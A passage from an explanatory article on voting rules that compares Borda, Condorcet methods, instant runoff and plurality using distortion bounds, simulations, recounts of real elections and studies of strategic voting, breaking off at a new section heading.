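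They also describe a rule of this kind that never exceeds 3.8284, or 3.3346 with five or six candidates. It extends the idea behind Copeland's guarantee by comparing candidates through longer chains without letting the bound grow at each step. A rule published in 2025 had already lowered the figure to 3.9312, below the 4.236 that Gkatzelis and colleagues described in 2020 as the best such rules could do. These results are mildly encouraging for Foley and Maskin's proposal to let voters choose within each pair of candidates instead of ranking them all, because a good enough rule would lose little of the guarantee.

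Lotteries can achieve a ratio below 3. In the example with half the voters at B, tossing a coin between A and B gives an average total distance of 100, twice the total for electing B. Goel and colleagues give a similar example in which three voters form a cycle by ranking the candidates A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. With the distances they choose, the total is 6 for A, 4 for B and 2 for C. Electing A gives a ratio of 3, but a lottery that gives each candidate an equal chance has an average total of 4, which is a ratio of 2.

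Drawing one ballot at random and electing its first choice has a distortion just under 3. Cai, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion*, present a lottery that achieves 2.1248, and no lottery can do better than 2.11264. Such lotteries may give many candidates a chance of winning, including some whom most voters find unacceptable. Seddighin and Seddighin (2026), in *Beating Metric Distortion 3 by Randomizing over Two Candidates*, prove that a lottery between just two candidates can beat 3, though the improvement they can guarantee is tiny.

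### How the rules do on average

A worst case may almost never happen. *A comparison of efficiency of multicandidate electoral systems* (Merrill, 1984) simulated elections to measure how well seven systems do on average. It compared them by social utility, the voters' average satisfaction with the winner. A rule scores 100 per cent if it always elects the candidate with the highest social utility, and 0 if it does no better than choosing a candidate at random.

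Accurate Democracy's *Comparison of Voting Systems* reprints results from Merrill's later book for elections with five candidates and 1,000 voters. In the "random society", preferences follow no pattern. In the spatial models, voters' positions on each of two or four issues form a bell curve, and positions on different issues are either related or unrelated. The candidates are either as spread out as the voters or half as spread out. Each range below covers the four spatial models with the same candidate spread.

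| Rule | Random society (%) | Candidates as spread out as voters (%) | Candidates half as spread out (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 70 | 64 to 93 | −1 to 52 |
| Two-round | 81 | 86 to 98 | 28 to 75 |
| Instant runoff | 82 | 88 to 98 | 40 to 82 |
| Black | 93 | 97 to 99 | 96 to 98 |
| Borda | 95 | 98 to 99 | 96 to 99 |

Borda does slightly better than Black's rule, the Condorcet method that uses Borda only when there is no Condorcet winner. Rules that rely on first preferences do much worse when the candidates are moderates, because the centre squeeze is then more common. In one model, plurality does slightly worse than a random choice.

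The candidate with the highest utility was the Condorcet winner in only 78 to 90 per cent of these simulated elections. Merrill concluded that electing the Condorcet winner and maximising utility are "very different" aims. But Black's score shows that Condorcet winners usually have high utility even when another candidate has more. As Accurate Democracy points out, the scale also exaggerates the gaps between rules, because it measures only the improvement over a random choice.

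Real voters' ratings of candidates support the same conclusion. Merrill and Tideman (1991), in *The relative efficiency of approval and Condorcet voting procedures*, used surveys from the American presidential elections of 1972 to 1984, in which people rated candidates on a "feeling thermometer", and treated the ratings as utilities. A Condorcet method and approval voting, in which people vote for as many candidates as they like, elected candidates with very similar average utility. Plurality's winners had significantly less. This comparison requires assuming that one person's rating of 70 means the same as another's, but not that distance measures intensity.

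Holliday and Pacuit returned to the question in *The social utility of voting revisited* (2024), which Holliday cites as evidence that Condorcet methods elect highly representative candidates. Mathematica's *A Head-to-Head Comparison of Alternative Voting Rules* reports more than half a million simulated Senate elections, including some with polarised electorates and truncated ballots, with voters based on the American National Election Studies. It finds a "stark, consistent performance gap" between Condorcet methods and other rules, but very little difference among the Condorcet methods. However, one of its tests is whether the winner is "majority preferred", which favours Condorcet methods almost by definition.

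Merrill's simulations assume complete, sincere rankings, which suits Borda especially well. Borda's score might fall if many voters ranked only one candidate or deliberately ranked a strong rival last.

### Why Borda's average is so much better than its worst case

Borda's worst case depends on an unlikely combination of circumstances. In the example with five candidates, the four other than B stand together, far from most of the voters. The 20 voters in the middle are almost indifferent, yet they all put B last. If each ranked the five in a random order, B would get about 40 points from them instead of none and would win easily.

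When candidates are spread out, the gap between two of them in a voter's ranking is a better indication of how much closer one is to the voter than the other. Feld and Grofman proved in *The Borda count in n-dimensional issue space* (1988) that if every position on a line is a possible choice, the Borda winner and the Condorcet winner are the same. The two winners almost always differ in several dimensions, but Merrill's results suggest that the difference in utility is usually small.

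Even the 3-to-1 loss with two candidates requires unusual conditions. For a ratio near 3, almost half the voters must be very close to the better candidate and most of the rest must be almost equally far from both. *Of the People* (2017) studies majority rule when both candidates are drawn at random from the voters, and finds that the expected ratio is between 1.5 and 2 in the least favourable space.

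The guarantees also change if voters sometimes make mistakes. Goyal and Sarmasarkar assume that voters rank candidates partly at random and are more likely to reverse two candidates who are almost equally far from them. In the two-candidate example, the 50 voters in the middle would split about evenly, and B would win by about 75 to 25. The errors of nearly indifferent voters cancel out, so the result reflects how strongly people feel.

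*Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (Alipour and Goyal, 2026) uses utilities between 0 and 1 instead of distances. Distortion then compares the best candidate's total utility with the winner's. If voters rank candidates without errors, the distortion of Borda and Copeland has no finite limit. With errors, both rules have the same upper bound on distortion, which depends on β, a measure of how accurately voters rank, but not on the number of candidates.

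| Rule | Distances, no errors | Distances, with errors | Utilities, with errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 2m − 1 | Grows in proportion to m | Grows with m, up to a limit set by β |
| Borda | 2m − 1 | No more than a constant | At most β(1 + e^−β)/(1 − e^−β) |
| Copeland | 5 | At most 2 | At most β(1 + e^−β)/(1 − e^−β) |
| Plurality Veto | 3 | Grows at least as fast as the cube root of m | Grows at least as fast as log m |

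Voters' ranking errors make the share of voters who rank one candidate above another a rough measure of how much voters care. Those who care a lot mostly rank the two correctly, while those who barely care split almost evenly. Borda and Copeland both use these shares. Copeland's rule doesn't count the size of each victory, but this doesn't weaken its upper bound. Plurality still does poorly when similar candidates split the vote. Plurality Veto does badly because it uses only each ballot's top choice and lowest remaining candidate, discarding most of the comparisons that would let errors cancel out.

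How much this helps Borda depends on how many mistakes voters make. The middle column assumes that when one candidate is twice as far away as another, voters rank the farther one higher a fifth of the time. If they did so only 6 per cent of the time, Borda's distortion would again grow, roughly as the square root of the number of candidates. The guarantee in the utility model also weakens as voters become more accurate. When β is 5, voters reverse two candidates whose utilities differ by 0.2 about 27 per cent of the time, and the shared bound is 5.1. When β is 10, they do so 12 per cent of the time, and the bound is 10.

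The models also assume that voters make their mistakes independently. This may be wrong in a polarised electorate, where lukewarm voters may all follow the same party label. If the 50 voters in the middle do that, their small preferences for A don't cancel out, and the ballots again show a tie between A and B.

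## How often do the rules disagree on real ballots?

Researchers can recount the ballots from a real election under any rule that uses rankings, so they don't need a model of voters' mistakes. The psychologist Michel Regenwetter and his colleagues did this with elections at the American Psychological Association. They found that instant runoff, a Condorcet method, the Borda count and plurality largely agreed, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Unexpected Consensus Among Voting Methods*. This was surprising because thought experiments and simulations had suggested that the rules were irreconcilable. Researchers now have much larger collections of ballots, mainly from American cities, Scottish councils and Australian states.

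### How common are Condorcet winners?

In *BallotRank*, Todd and Volić (2026) looked for Condorcet winners in four collections. The averages for online polls cover only the polls that had a Condorcet winner.

| Collection | Elections | With a Condorcet winner | Average candidates | Average voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 538 | 536 (99.6%) | 5 | 70,794 |
| Scottish councils | 1,070 | 1,056 (98.7%) | 7 | 5,125 |
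| Australia | 328 | 328 (100%) | 6 | 48,475 |
| Online polls | 22,309 | 16,425 (73.6%) | 9 | 33 |

The polls come from the Condorcet Internet Voting Service, a free website where anyone can set up a ranked vote. One reason so many lack a Condorcet winner is that small groups often tie. If ten people choose between two options by tossing coins, they split evenly about a quarter of the time, while a thousand people do so only 2.5 per cent of the time. A tie for the lead leaves a poll without a Condorcet winner even if the majorities don't form a cycle, so the 26 per cent of polls without one can't all be counted as cycles.

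Andrew Myers, who runs the service, found a Condorcet winner in 83 per cent of its nonpolitical polls with at least ten votes and in 98.8 per cent of those with at least 300, according to Electowiki's *Condorcet winner criterion*. This suggests that the number of voters explains most of the contrast. The number of options probably matters less, since Scottish elections average seven candidates and almost always have a Condorcet winner. Cycles are also less likely in public elections because voters tend to judge candidates by party or ideology, while a group choosing a film may have no such shared scale.

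Survey results for national elections are similar. In *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox* (2025), Barbaro and Kurella used post-election surveys from 253 elections in 59 countries, in which people rated up to nine parties or candidates on an 11-point scale. They turned the ratings into rankings and compared every pair. None of the 212 parliamentary elections had a majority cycle. Of the 41 presidential elections, only Peru's in 2011 had one, and it disappeared when they weighted the sample to correct for under-represented voters. Alejandro Toledo was then the Condorcet winner in 96.7 per cent of 10,000 random resamples.

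This evidence doesn't depend on how people fill in a ballot under a particular rule. But it treats each country as a single district, and a survey of about 1,700 people is too small to determine the winner of a very close contest. Barbaro and Kurella also cite earlier research that found likely cycles in Denmark's 1994 election and the 2016 American presidential election.

### Minneapolis, 2021

One of the two American elections without a Condorcet winner was for the Ward 2 seat on the Minneapolis city council in 2021. Voters could rank up to three of the five candidates. Instant runoff first eliminated Tom Anderson, a Democrat, and Guy Gaskin, a Republican. That left Yusra Arab, also a Democrat, the Green incumbent Cam Gordon and the democratic socialist Robin Wonsley Worlobah. McCune and Wilson give the ballots at this stage:

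| Highest-ranked of the three | Arab next | Gordon next | Worlobah next | Neither | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arab | – | 908 | 756 | 1,572 | 3,236 |
| Gordon | 801 | – | 1,177 | 822 | 2,800 |
| Worlobah | 1,088 | 1,299 | – | 492 | 2,879 |

Gordon was eliminated next, and Worlobah beat Arab by 4,056 to 4,037. But Arab beats Gordon by 4,324 to 4,099, and Gordon beats Worlobah by 3,708 to 3,635, which completes the cycle. If ten voters who ranked Worlobah above Arab had reversed that order, Arab would have been the Condorcet winner.

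The three tie under Copeland's rule, because each beats Anderson, Gaskin and one of the other two. All five versions of the Borda count that Fox and Bruyns tested elect Arab. Minimax also elects Arab when defeats are measured by margin, since Arab's only loss is by 19 votes.

Todd and Volić nevertheless list Worlobah as the minimax winner. Their result fits another common measure of a defeat's size, the number of voters who preferred the winning candidate. Worlobah's defeat is the smallest by this measure, because 3,708 voters preferred Gordon to Worlobah, while 4,056 preferred Worlobah to Arab and 4,324 preferred Arab to Gordon. The two measures always agree when every voter ranks every candidate. They disagree here because far more voters left both Gordon and Worlobah off their ballots than left off both candidates in either of the other pairs.

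The rules disagree even on which of the three was the weakest. Worlobah, who won the seat, comes last under Bucklin voting. With only these three candidates in the count, Gordon comes last under the averaged Borda count and Worlobah under the untreated one. Arab comes last if every unranked candidate gets as many points as a second choice.

The other American cycle was in a 2022 school board election in Oakland, California. Mike Hutchinson beat Nick Resnick, Resnick beat Pecolia Manigo, and Manigo beat Hutchinson by fewer than 50 votes. Officials first declared Resnick the winner, then found an error in their instant-runoff count and gave the seat to Hutchinson. Minimax also elects Hutchinson, but four of Fox and Bruyns's five Borda counts elect Resnick.

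The choice between Condorcet methods matters only when there is no Condorcet winner, as in cycles like these. That happened in only 16 of the 1,936 elections in the American, Scottish and Australian collections. Minimax, ranked pairs and Schulze's method agreed on the winner in 14 of those, and the other two involved ties. BallotRank, Todd and Volić's adaptation of Google's algorithm for ranking web pages, agreed with the other three in only six of the 16. Someone choosing between minimax and ranked pairs for a city council can probably decide on simplicity alone.

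### When instant runoff misses the Condorcet winner

*An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States, 2004-2022* (Graham-Squire and McCune, 2023) covers 182 single-seat elections in which no candidate had a majority of first preferences. All but one, in Minneapolis, had a Condorcet winner, and instant runoff elected that candidate in 179 of those 181 elections. The two exceptions were Burlington in 2009 and Alaska's special election of August 2022.

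That is a failure rate of 1.1 per cent. Including the hundred or more elections that someone won outright on first preferences would lower it to about 0.7 per cent or less. Two cases are too few for a precise estimate. If the 181 elections were a random sample, the true rate could plausibly be from 0.1 to 4 per cent. Other collections contain a few more cases. McCune and Wilson mention the 2021 elections for mayor of Hunters Hill, Australia, and for council in Moab, Utah.

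Other pairs of rules disagree much more often. McCune and McCune (2024) recounted more than 200 American elections under plurality, a runoff between the top two, instant runoff, a Condorcet method, Bucklin voting and two versions of the Borda count. They concluded that the choice of rule matters less often than much of the theory suggests. But Fox and Bruyns report that the pair that disagreed most, plurality and one of the Borda counts, had the same winner in only about 76 per cent of these elections. The frequency of disagreement therefore depends very much on which two rules are compared.

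The Institute for Mathematics and Democracy (IMD), an American research group, has examined about 4,000 elections, roughly half of them political. IMD's *Empirical analysis of ranked choice voting methods* reports that instant runoff and Condorcet methods nearly always agree, and concludes that the choice between them makes little practical difference. IMD prefers instant runoff because it is easier to run. The finding could also reassure people who worry that a Condorcet method would keep electing obscure compromise candidates, since it would almost always elect the instant-runoff winner.

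These studies are not fully independent, because much of the American evidence comes from the same few hundred elections. Graham-Squire and McCune took 147 of their 182 elections from McCune and McCune's collection, and several of the studies use a public ballot archive from FairVote, which campaigns for ranked choice voting.

### Five versions of the Borda count

Fox and Bruyns recounted 421 American elections from 2004 to 2023. Besides the untreated, modified and averaged counts, they tried two others that give more weight to the top of the ballot. With six candidates, the exponential count gives 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1 points, and the quadratic count gives 16, 11, 7, 4, 2 and 1. Both divide the leftover points among unranked candidates, as the averaged count does. With three candidates, both use the 4, 2, 1 scale that would have elected Vance in Alaska's House District 6.

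The table gives the percentage of elections in which each problem occurred or was possible. The first column covers the 228 elections in which a candidate had a majority of first preferences, the second covers the 419 with a Condorcet winner, and the last covers the 396 with ten or fewer candidates.

| Version | Majority winner defeated | Condorcet winner defeated | Shorter ballots could change the winner | Ranking a compromise first could change the winner | Removing losers would change the winner |
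|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged | 0.4 | 3.1 | 22.3 | 13.8 | 4.3 |
| Untreated | 1.3 | 4.8 | 46.6 | 10.0 | 3.3 |
| Modified | 1.3 | 5.5 | 0 | 20.4 | 9.6 |
| Exponential | 0 | 2.6 | 12.1 | 17.6 | 4.8 |
| Quadratic | 0 | 3.3 | 17.8 | 16.6 | 5.1 |

The first column amounts to one defeat under the averaged count, Vance's, and three under each of the untreated and modified counts. So Borda rarely overruled an outright majority on these ballots, although the best-known objection to it is that it can.

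One of the untreated count's three cases was a 2018 council election in San Leandro, California, with only two candidates. 11,902 voters ranked Aguilar first and 11,358 ranked Thomas first. But more of Aguilar's supporters than Thomas's also ranked the other candidate, which gave that candidate a point. Thomas would therefore have won under the untreated count, by 30,286 points to 30,226. The untreated count is hard to defend for public use because it can get even a two-candidate election wrong.

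Comparing the second column with instant runoff's 1.1 per cent makes Borda look better than it should, because Fox and Bruyns include elections with a majority winner and Graham-Squire and McCune exclude them. Without those elections, 12 of 191 Condorcet winners (6.3 per cent) lose under the averaged count. The rate for the other versions ranges from 5.8 per cent under the exponential count to 10.5 per cent under the modified count.

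Some of these defeats are very narrow. In the 2021 Democratic primary for Queens borough president in New York City, Richards had 80,491 first preferences, Crowley 80,299 and Van Bramer 34,306. Richards beats Crowley head to head by 92,222 to 91,153 and also beats Van Bramer, so Richards is the Condorcet winner and wins under instant runoff. But all five Borda counts elect Crowley. More of Richards's supporters ranked Crowley second than Crowley's supporters ranked Richards second, so Crowley beat Van Bramer by more than Richards did. With Richards and Crowley this close, it is hard to call either result unjust.

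The figures for shorter ballots measure how often voters could have elected a losing candidate by ranking fewer candidates, not how often they did. For each losing candidate, Fox and Bruyns took every ballot that ranked the loser above the winner and cut it off just before the winner's name. If this didn't elect the loser, they looked for other ways of shortening the ballots that might. Changing the result this way would often take thousands of voters acting together. Even so, the untreated count's figure of 46.6 per cent shows that it strongly rewards short ballots. The modified count removes this opportunity but does worse in most of the other columns.

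Sana and colleagues are more favourable to Borda. They recounted 1,070 Scottish elections and scored each rule on how well its full ranking of the candidates respected pairwise majorities, and on how little that ranking changed when one candidate was removed. Borda most often came top on both measures, ahead of STV, plurality and two rules that give one point to each of a voter's first two or first three choices. But they did not test a Condorcet method. When there are no cycles or ties, ranking the candidates by their Copeland scores respects every pairwise majority, so Copeland would have scored perfectly on the first measure in those elections.

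A rule can also score poorly on these measures and still elect the same candidate as the other rules. In Renfrewshire's Ward 2 in 2022, Borda scored 1 for respecting majorities and STV scored 0.44, but all five rules put Cathy McEwan first.

### The weakest of three

Instant runoff can elect a reasonable candidate even when it doesn't elect the Condorcet winner, so McCune and Wilson asked how often it elects the weakest of three candidates. Because few of the elections they used had exactly three candidates, they ran each instant-runoff count until three remained. They then checked whether the winner came last of the three under the Borda count or Bucklin voting.

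They did this with the actual ballots and again after filling in those that ranked only one of the three candidates. For example, if 100 voters ranked only A, and A's other supporters preferred B to C by 30 to 20, the researchers added B as the second preference on 60 of the 100 ballots and C on the other 40. With complete ballots, they could also check whether the instant-runoff winner had the most last-place rankings. The table gives the number of elections in which that winner was the weakest of the three by each measure.

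| Collection | Elections | Averaged Borda, actual ballots | Bucklin, actual ballots | Borda, completed | Bucklin, completed | Most last places, completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 325 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 11 | 19 |
| Scotland | 1,128 | 4 | 26 | 17 | 62 | 101 |
| United States | 401 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 9 | 11 |

The two American cases based on actual ballots are Minneapolis and Moab. The highest rate in the table is 9 per cent, for Scottish winners who received the most last-place rankings, and most of the other rates are well under 5 per cent.

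These figures are considerably higher in polarised simulations. In one, voters and candidates have positions on two issues, and on each issue half the positions cluster around −1 and half around 1. With complete ballots, instant runoff elects the candidate with the lowest Borda score in 12.1 per cent of elections, compared with 0.3 per cent when positions on both issues form a single bell curve. If each voter has a 35 per cent chance of ranking only one candidate, instant runoff elects the candidate with the greatest total distance from the voters in 21.2 per cent of elections, compared with 2.7 per cent with complete ballots.

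A simplified case suggests why short ballots matter so much here. Suppose two camps have 50 voters each. One has a single candidate, and the other has two, with 30 and 20 first preferences. When the candidate with 20 is eliminated, only 65 per cent of those ballots, or 13, transfer to the other candidate in the same camp. The lone candidate then wins by 50 to 43, however extreme they are. That candidate also beats both rivals head to head on these ballots, so a Condorcet method would elect them too. This fits McCune and Wilson's finding that, once ballots are truncated, the two methods elect the most distant candidate about equally often.

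If the camps have 60 and 40 voters and the larger one's two candidates have 36 and 24 first preferences, the larger camp still wins by about 52 to 40 despite the lost ballots. In McCune and Wilson's simulation with a 60–40 split on both issues, truncation raises the rate only from 3.6 to 3.9 per cent. The 21 per cent figure therefore seems to depend on the electorate being evenly divided as well as polarised.

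### Ballots cast for another count

Many elections would have the same winner under almost any rule. In more than half of Fox and Bruyns's 421 elections, someone had a majority of first preferences, so of the main single-winner rules only the Borda count could have elected anyone else. Scottish elections are a harder test because few have a majority winner. Wellesley College's *Studying RCV methods with real election data* counts only 13 in 1,128 elections. But most of these elections filled three or four seats, and Scottish voters often rank only as many candidates as there are seats.

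Short ballots are common in America too. In 95 of Graham-Squire and McCune's 182 elections, the instant-runoff winner finished with less than half of all the votes cast, because so many ballots were exhausted. This happened in 57 of the 72 elections where voters weren't allowed to rank every candidate, but in only 38 of the other 110. The lowest share was 24.3 per cent, in a 2010 election for San Francisco's Board of Supervisors. When ballots are this short, a recount can't show whether a voter had no further preference or no room to express one.

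Fox and Bruyns accept that people might have voted differently under a Borda count, but they expect this to have little effect on how often majority and Condorcet winners lose. Their own results give a reason to doubt that. Under the averaged count, Condorcet winners lose in 3 per cent of elections, but shorter ballots could have changed the winner in 22 per cent, so a moderate change in how many candidates people rank might matter more than those losses.

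The candidates might also have been different, since parties in Scotland often nominate several people when there are several seats to win and would have less reason to do so for one seat. McCune and Wilson tested the effect by recounting the same 1,128 elections with only one candidate from each party, the one with the most support under a Borda count. On completed ballots, the number of elections in which the instant-runoff winner had the most last places fell from 101 to 38.

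## When do strategic votes, extra candidates or extra support change the winner?

Recounts of real ballots assume that people ranked the candidates sincerely, but voters can sometimes get a better result by ranking them insincerely. Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 proved that there are such elections under every rule that always picks a single winner without using chance, unless one voter dictates the result or fewer than three candidates can ever win.

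The theorem does not show how often this happens or who gains. If sincere ballots elect the Condorcet winner, only a minority can gain from changing the result. If they elect someone else, insincere votes may help the majority that prefers the Condorcet winner.

### Burying a rival

Suppose 45 voters rank three candidates in the order B, A, C; 40 rank them A, B, C; and 15 rank them C, A, B. A is the Condorcet winner, beating B by 55 to 45 and C by 85 to 15. The Borda count also elects A, with 140 points to B's 130 and C's 30.

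B's supporters can bury A by ranking B, C, A, even though they think C is the worst. A's Borda score falls to 95, and B wins. The same tactic also elects B under minimax. C now beats A by 60 to 40, while A still beats B and B still beats C, and B wins this cycle because its 10-vote defeat is the smallest. Under Copeland's rule the cycle is a three-way tie, which B may win on the tie-break. A minority of 45 can therefore beat a majority of 55 under Borda and minimax, and perhaps under Copeland.

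A's supporters can retaliate by ranking A, C, B. If both groups vote strategically, C has 115 Borda points to A's 95 and B's 90, and also beats both of them head to head. Borda and every Condorcet method then elect a candidate whom 85 of the 100 voters actually consider the worst.

A majority can bury a rival too, as the 51 could have done to elect A under Borda in the 51 to 49 election. But burying can backfire. In Foley's example of a centre squeeze, if Red's 35 supporters rank Purple last, both Borda and minimax elect Blue, the candidate those supporters like least.

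Instant runoff and the two-round system don't reward burying, because a voter's lower preferences count only after the candidates they ranked higher have been eliminated. *Statistical Evaluation of Voting Rules* (Green-Armytage, Tideman and Cosman, 2015) warns that the long-run effects of burying are poorly understood, because the commonly used single-winner rules give voters no reason to try it.

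### Running more candidates

Under Borda, a party can also gain by running several similar candidates. Suppose 51 voters support one party and 49 another, and everyone ranks each party's candidates in the same order. Each voter puts their own party's leading candidate ahead of the other party's by as many points as their own party has candidates. The party with 51 supporters therefore wins only if 51 times its number of candidates is more than 49 times the other party's number.

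If each party runs one candidate, the larger party wins. If the smaller party runs two, it wins by 98 to 51 on this measure, and the larger party must run a second candidate to regain the lead. The smaller party can keep winning by running one more candidate than its rival until the larger party has 25 candidates. Instant runoff and Copeland's rule always elect the larger party, because its voters are a solid majority.

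Other rules can give candidates a reason to leave a race. In simulations for *Strategic Voting and Nomination* (Green-Armytage, 2013), plurality was the most vulnerable to this.

Kiribati, a Pacific island country, uses the Borda count to nominate candidates for president. According to Fox and Bruyns, each member of the legislature ranks four colleagues, and the four with the most points go on to a national plurality election. A member can easily bury a popular rival by leaving that person off the list.

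If legislators give 4, 3, 2 and 1 points to their top four choices, a bloc of more than eight-thirteenths of the legislature (61.5 per cent) can fill all four nominations and leave the public with no opposition candidate. Its members spread their rankings evenly over the same four people, so each of the four gets an average of 2.5 points per member. The other legislators can give their own favourite at most 4 points each, which is too few to overtake any of the four. A smaller faction can use its lower rankings to nominate weak opponents or people who will split a rival's vote. A few dozen legislators can agree on such a plan much more easily than thousands of voters can.

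### Abandoning a favourite

Strategic voters under instant runoff and the two-round system usually compromise by putting an acceptable candidate with a better chance ahead of their favourite. In Alaska's special election, 34,049 voters ranked Palin first and Begich second, and got Peltola, their last choice. If 2,582 of them had put Begich first, Palin would have come last in the first count and Begich would have beaten Peltola, to the benefit of the majority that preferred him to her.

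Graham-Squire and McCune found such an opportunity for compromise voting in seven of their 182 American elections. They think Alaska's was the only one voters might have spotted in advance, because there were only three candidates and Palin was widely known and polarising. Her supporters seem not to have learned from it, because when the same three people stood again in November, with one minor candidate, Palin still got about 5,000 more first preferences than Begich. By then, Peltola had gained enough support to be the Condorcet winner.

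Compromising can also go wrong if too many people do it. In the 2008 election for county executive in Pierce County, Washington, the last three candidates were Bunney with 118,690 votes, McCarthy with 92,208 and Goings with about 77,400. McCarthy won. Bunney's supporters could have elected Goings if between about 14,800 and 26,500 of them had ranked Goings first. If fewer had done so, Goings would still have been eliminated, and if more had, Bunney would have been eliminated and McCarthy would have beaten Goings. McCarthy was the Condorcet winner, so this strategy would have helped a minority.

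### How often do voters have an opening?

Green-Armytage and colleagues built 126,637 three-candidate elections from 610 German surveys, conducted between 1977 and 2008, in which people rated politicians. For each election and rule, they checked whether any group of voters could change their ballots to elect someone they all preferred to the sincere winner, while everyone else voted sincerely. They also checked how often sincere voting elected the candidate with the highest total rating.

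| Rule | No group could manipulate (%) | Elects the highest-rated candidate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Instant runoff | 98.0 | 94.5 |
| Condorcet winner, otherwise instant runoff | 98.0 | 95.2 |
| Minimax | 84.6 | 95.2 |
| Total Vote Runoff | 84.4 | 95.2 |
| Plurality | 77.5 | 90.3 |
| Black | 76.9 | 95.2 |
| Borda | 62.3 | 95.4 |

Apart from plurality, the rules barely differ in the last column, but they differ greatly in how often voters could manipulate them. The rule in the second row, which elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and otherwise uses instant runoff, is as hard to manipulate as instant runoff.

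This follows from a more general result. Take any rule under which a majority can elect whomever it likes if it knows how everyone else is voting. Green-Armytage and colleagues prove that first checking for a Condorcet winner never gives voters a new opening. Ignoring ties, the argument has two steps:

1. If no group can manipulate the original rule in some election, its winner must be the Condorcet winner. Otherwise a majority would prefer someone else and could elect them.
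2. The combined rule elects the same person. Voters who prefer a rival are a minority, so they can't make that rival the Condorcet winner. At most, they can create a cycle, which brings back the original rule, and they couldn't win under that.

So burying is a problem with the way many Condorcet methods handle cycles, and electing the Condorcet winner doesn't by itself make a rule easy to manipulate.

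Durand (2026), in *Which Voting Rules Are More Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation?*, explains why some Condorcet methods are safer than others. When B's supporters bury A under C, the only voters sure to support A against C are those who rank A above both B and C. Minimax is safe if, for every pair of rivals B and C, these voters outnumber those who prefer B to A. In the burying example, only 40 voters ranked A above both, while 45 preferred B to A. Copeland's rule ignores margins, so C only has to beat A by one vote. A is sure to avoid that defeat only if more than half of all voters rank A above both B and C.

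Durand models this with an electorate in which a share θ of voters have the same ranking and everyone else's ranking is random. Each rule has a critical value of θ. In a large electorate, manipulation is almost always possible below that value and almost never above it. For minimax, the critical value is one-seventh. Above it, the share of voters who rank the leading candidate above two given rivals, θ + (1 − θ)/3, is larger than the share who prefer one of those rivals to the leader, (1 − θ)/2. Under Copeland's rule, the first share must exceed one half, so the critical value is a quarter.

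| Rule | 3 candidates (%) | 5 candidates (%) | 10 candidates (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instant runoff | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two-round | 0 | 9.1 | 14.9 |
| Minimax, ranked pairs, Schulze | 14.3 | 14.3 | 14.3 |
| Copeland | Depends on tie-break | 25 | 25 |
| Black | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Plurality | 14.3 | 23.1 | 28.6 |
| Borda | 25 | 50 | 72.7 |

The model is very simple, but it fits real preferences well. Durand tested it on 162 American instant-runoff elections and 2,243 sets of film ratings from Netflix, with small random changes to break ties and complete short ballots. With five candidates, the order of these rules was close to the predicted one in both collections. In the film data, voters could manipulate instant runoff less than 12 per cent of the time, whatever the number of candidates, while two-round voting became much more vulnerable as that number grew.

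These studies measure how often a group could change the winner by voting strategically, not how often groups try. To succeed, a group would have to know how everyone else was voting and persuade enough of its own members to cooperate.

### How many votes is a lie worth?

*How Many Votes Is a Lie Worth?* (Berker, Conitzer and colleagues, 2026) measures the power of a single insincere voter by the number of extra copies of their honest ballot needed to help them at least as much as their best possible lie. By this measure, Borda is the hardest rule to exploit.

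Under Borda with m candidates, a voter never needs more than m − 2 extra copies of their honest ballot to get a result at least as good as they could get by lying. Suppose a dishonest ballot elects X. That ballot puts X at most m − 1 points ahead of any candidate the voter likes less than X. Each honest ballot puts X at least one point ahead of every such candidate, so the original and m − 2 copies together put X at least m − 1 points ahead. X therefore does at least as well against these candidates as it did with the dishonest ballot, and the winner is X or someone the voter likes better.

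The figures for other rules grow with the number of voters. With five candidates and 1,000 voters, the worst case is 3 extra ballots for Borda, 500 for plurality, about 750 for minimax, at least 998 for Copeland, and 999 for both instant runoff and the two-round system. Under instant runoff, one dishonest ballot can change which candidate is eliminated, while extra honest ballots may go to a favourite who will lose anyway. Berker and colleagues also prove that if a rule treats all voters alike and gives every candidate some chance of winning, it cannot guarantee a lower figure than Borda's for electorates of every size.

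This reverses the earlier ranking, but the worst cases for instant runoff depend on near-ties. In Alaska, 2,582 voters who preferred Palin could have elected Begich by misreporting their preferences. With 5,241 more honest ballots from voters like them, Palin herself would have beaten Peltola, so each dishonest ballot was worth about two extra honest ones. For public elections, how often voters have an opportunity to vote strategically seems a better guide than the worst case, which a single voter could almost never recognise.

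### What people did in a laboratory

Van der Straeten, Laslier and colleagues (2010), in *Strategic, sincere, and heuristic voting under four election rules*, paid 734 people in France and Canada to vote. Five candidates stood at 1, 6, 10, 14 and 19 on a scale from 0 to 20, and the participants were spread evenly along it. One election was drawn at random, and each participant received 20 euros or Canadian dollars minus the distance between their position and the winner's. Groups voted four times in a row under the same rule and saw the results each time.

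The centrist at 10, the Condorcet winner, won 49 per cent of the plurality elections, 54 per cent of the two-round elections and 79 per cent of the approval elections, but none of the 16 instant-runoff elections. The moderates at 6 and 14 won nearly all the rest, and the extreme candidates never won. Under instant runoff, the participants mostly voted sincerely. The extreme candidates' votes then passed to the moderates, which led to the centrist's elimination.

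Under plurality, people learned to vote strategically. A model of fully strategic voters correctly predicted 54 per cent of votes in the first election and 87 per cent in the fourth. In the two-round elections, it predicted only 63 per cent by the fourth. A simpler model, in which people chose their favourite among the three leading candidates, predicted 76 per cent.

A voter at position 7 shows why the two-round system was harder. This voter would earn 19 euros if the candidate at 6 won, 17 if the centrist won and 13 if the candidate at 14 won. If the two moderate candidates, at 6 and 14, met in the second round, each would have an even chance of winning, so the voter would earn 16 euros on average. The centrist would beat either of them, so the voter would earn more by helping the centrist into the second round than by helping the favourite. Only 19 per cent of moderate voters in this kind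 of dilemma made the strategic choice, compared with 74 per cent of extreme voters, who usually had only to give up on a candidate with no chance. Voters may therefore miss many of the strategic opportunities counted in computer studies, especially when the best strategy is to abandon a favourite who has a good chance of winning.

### Losing by gaining support

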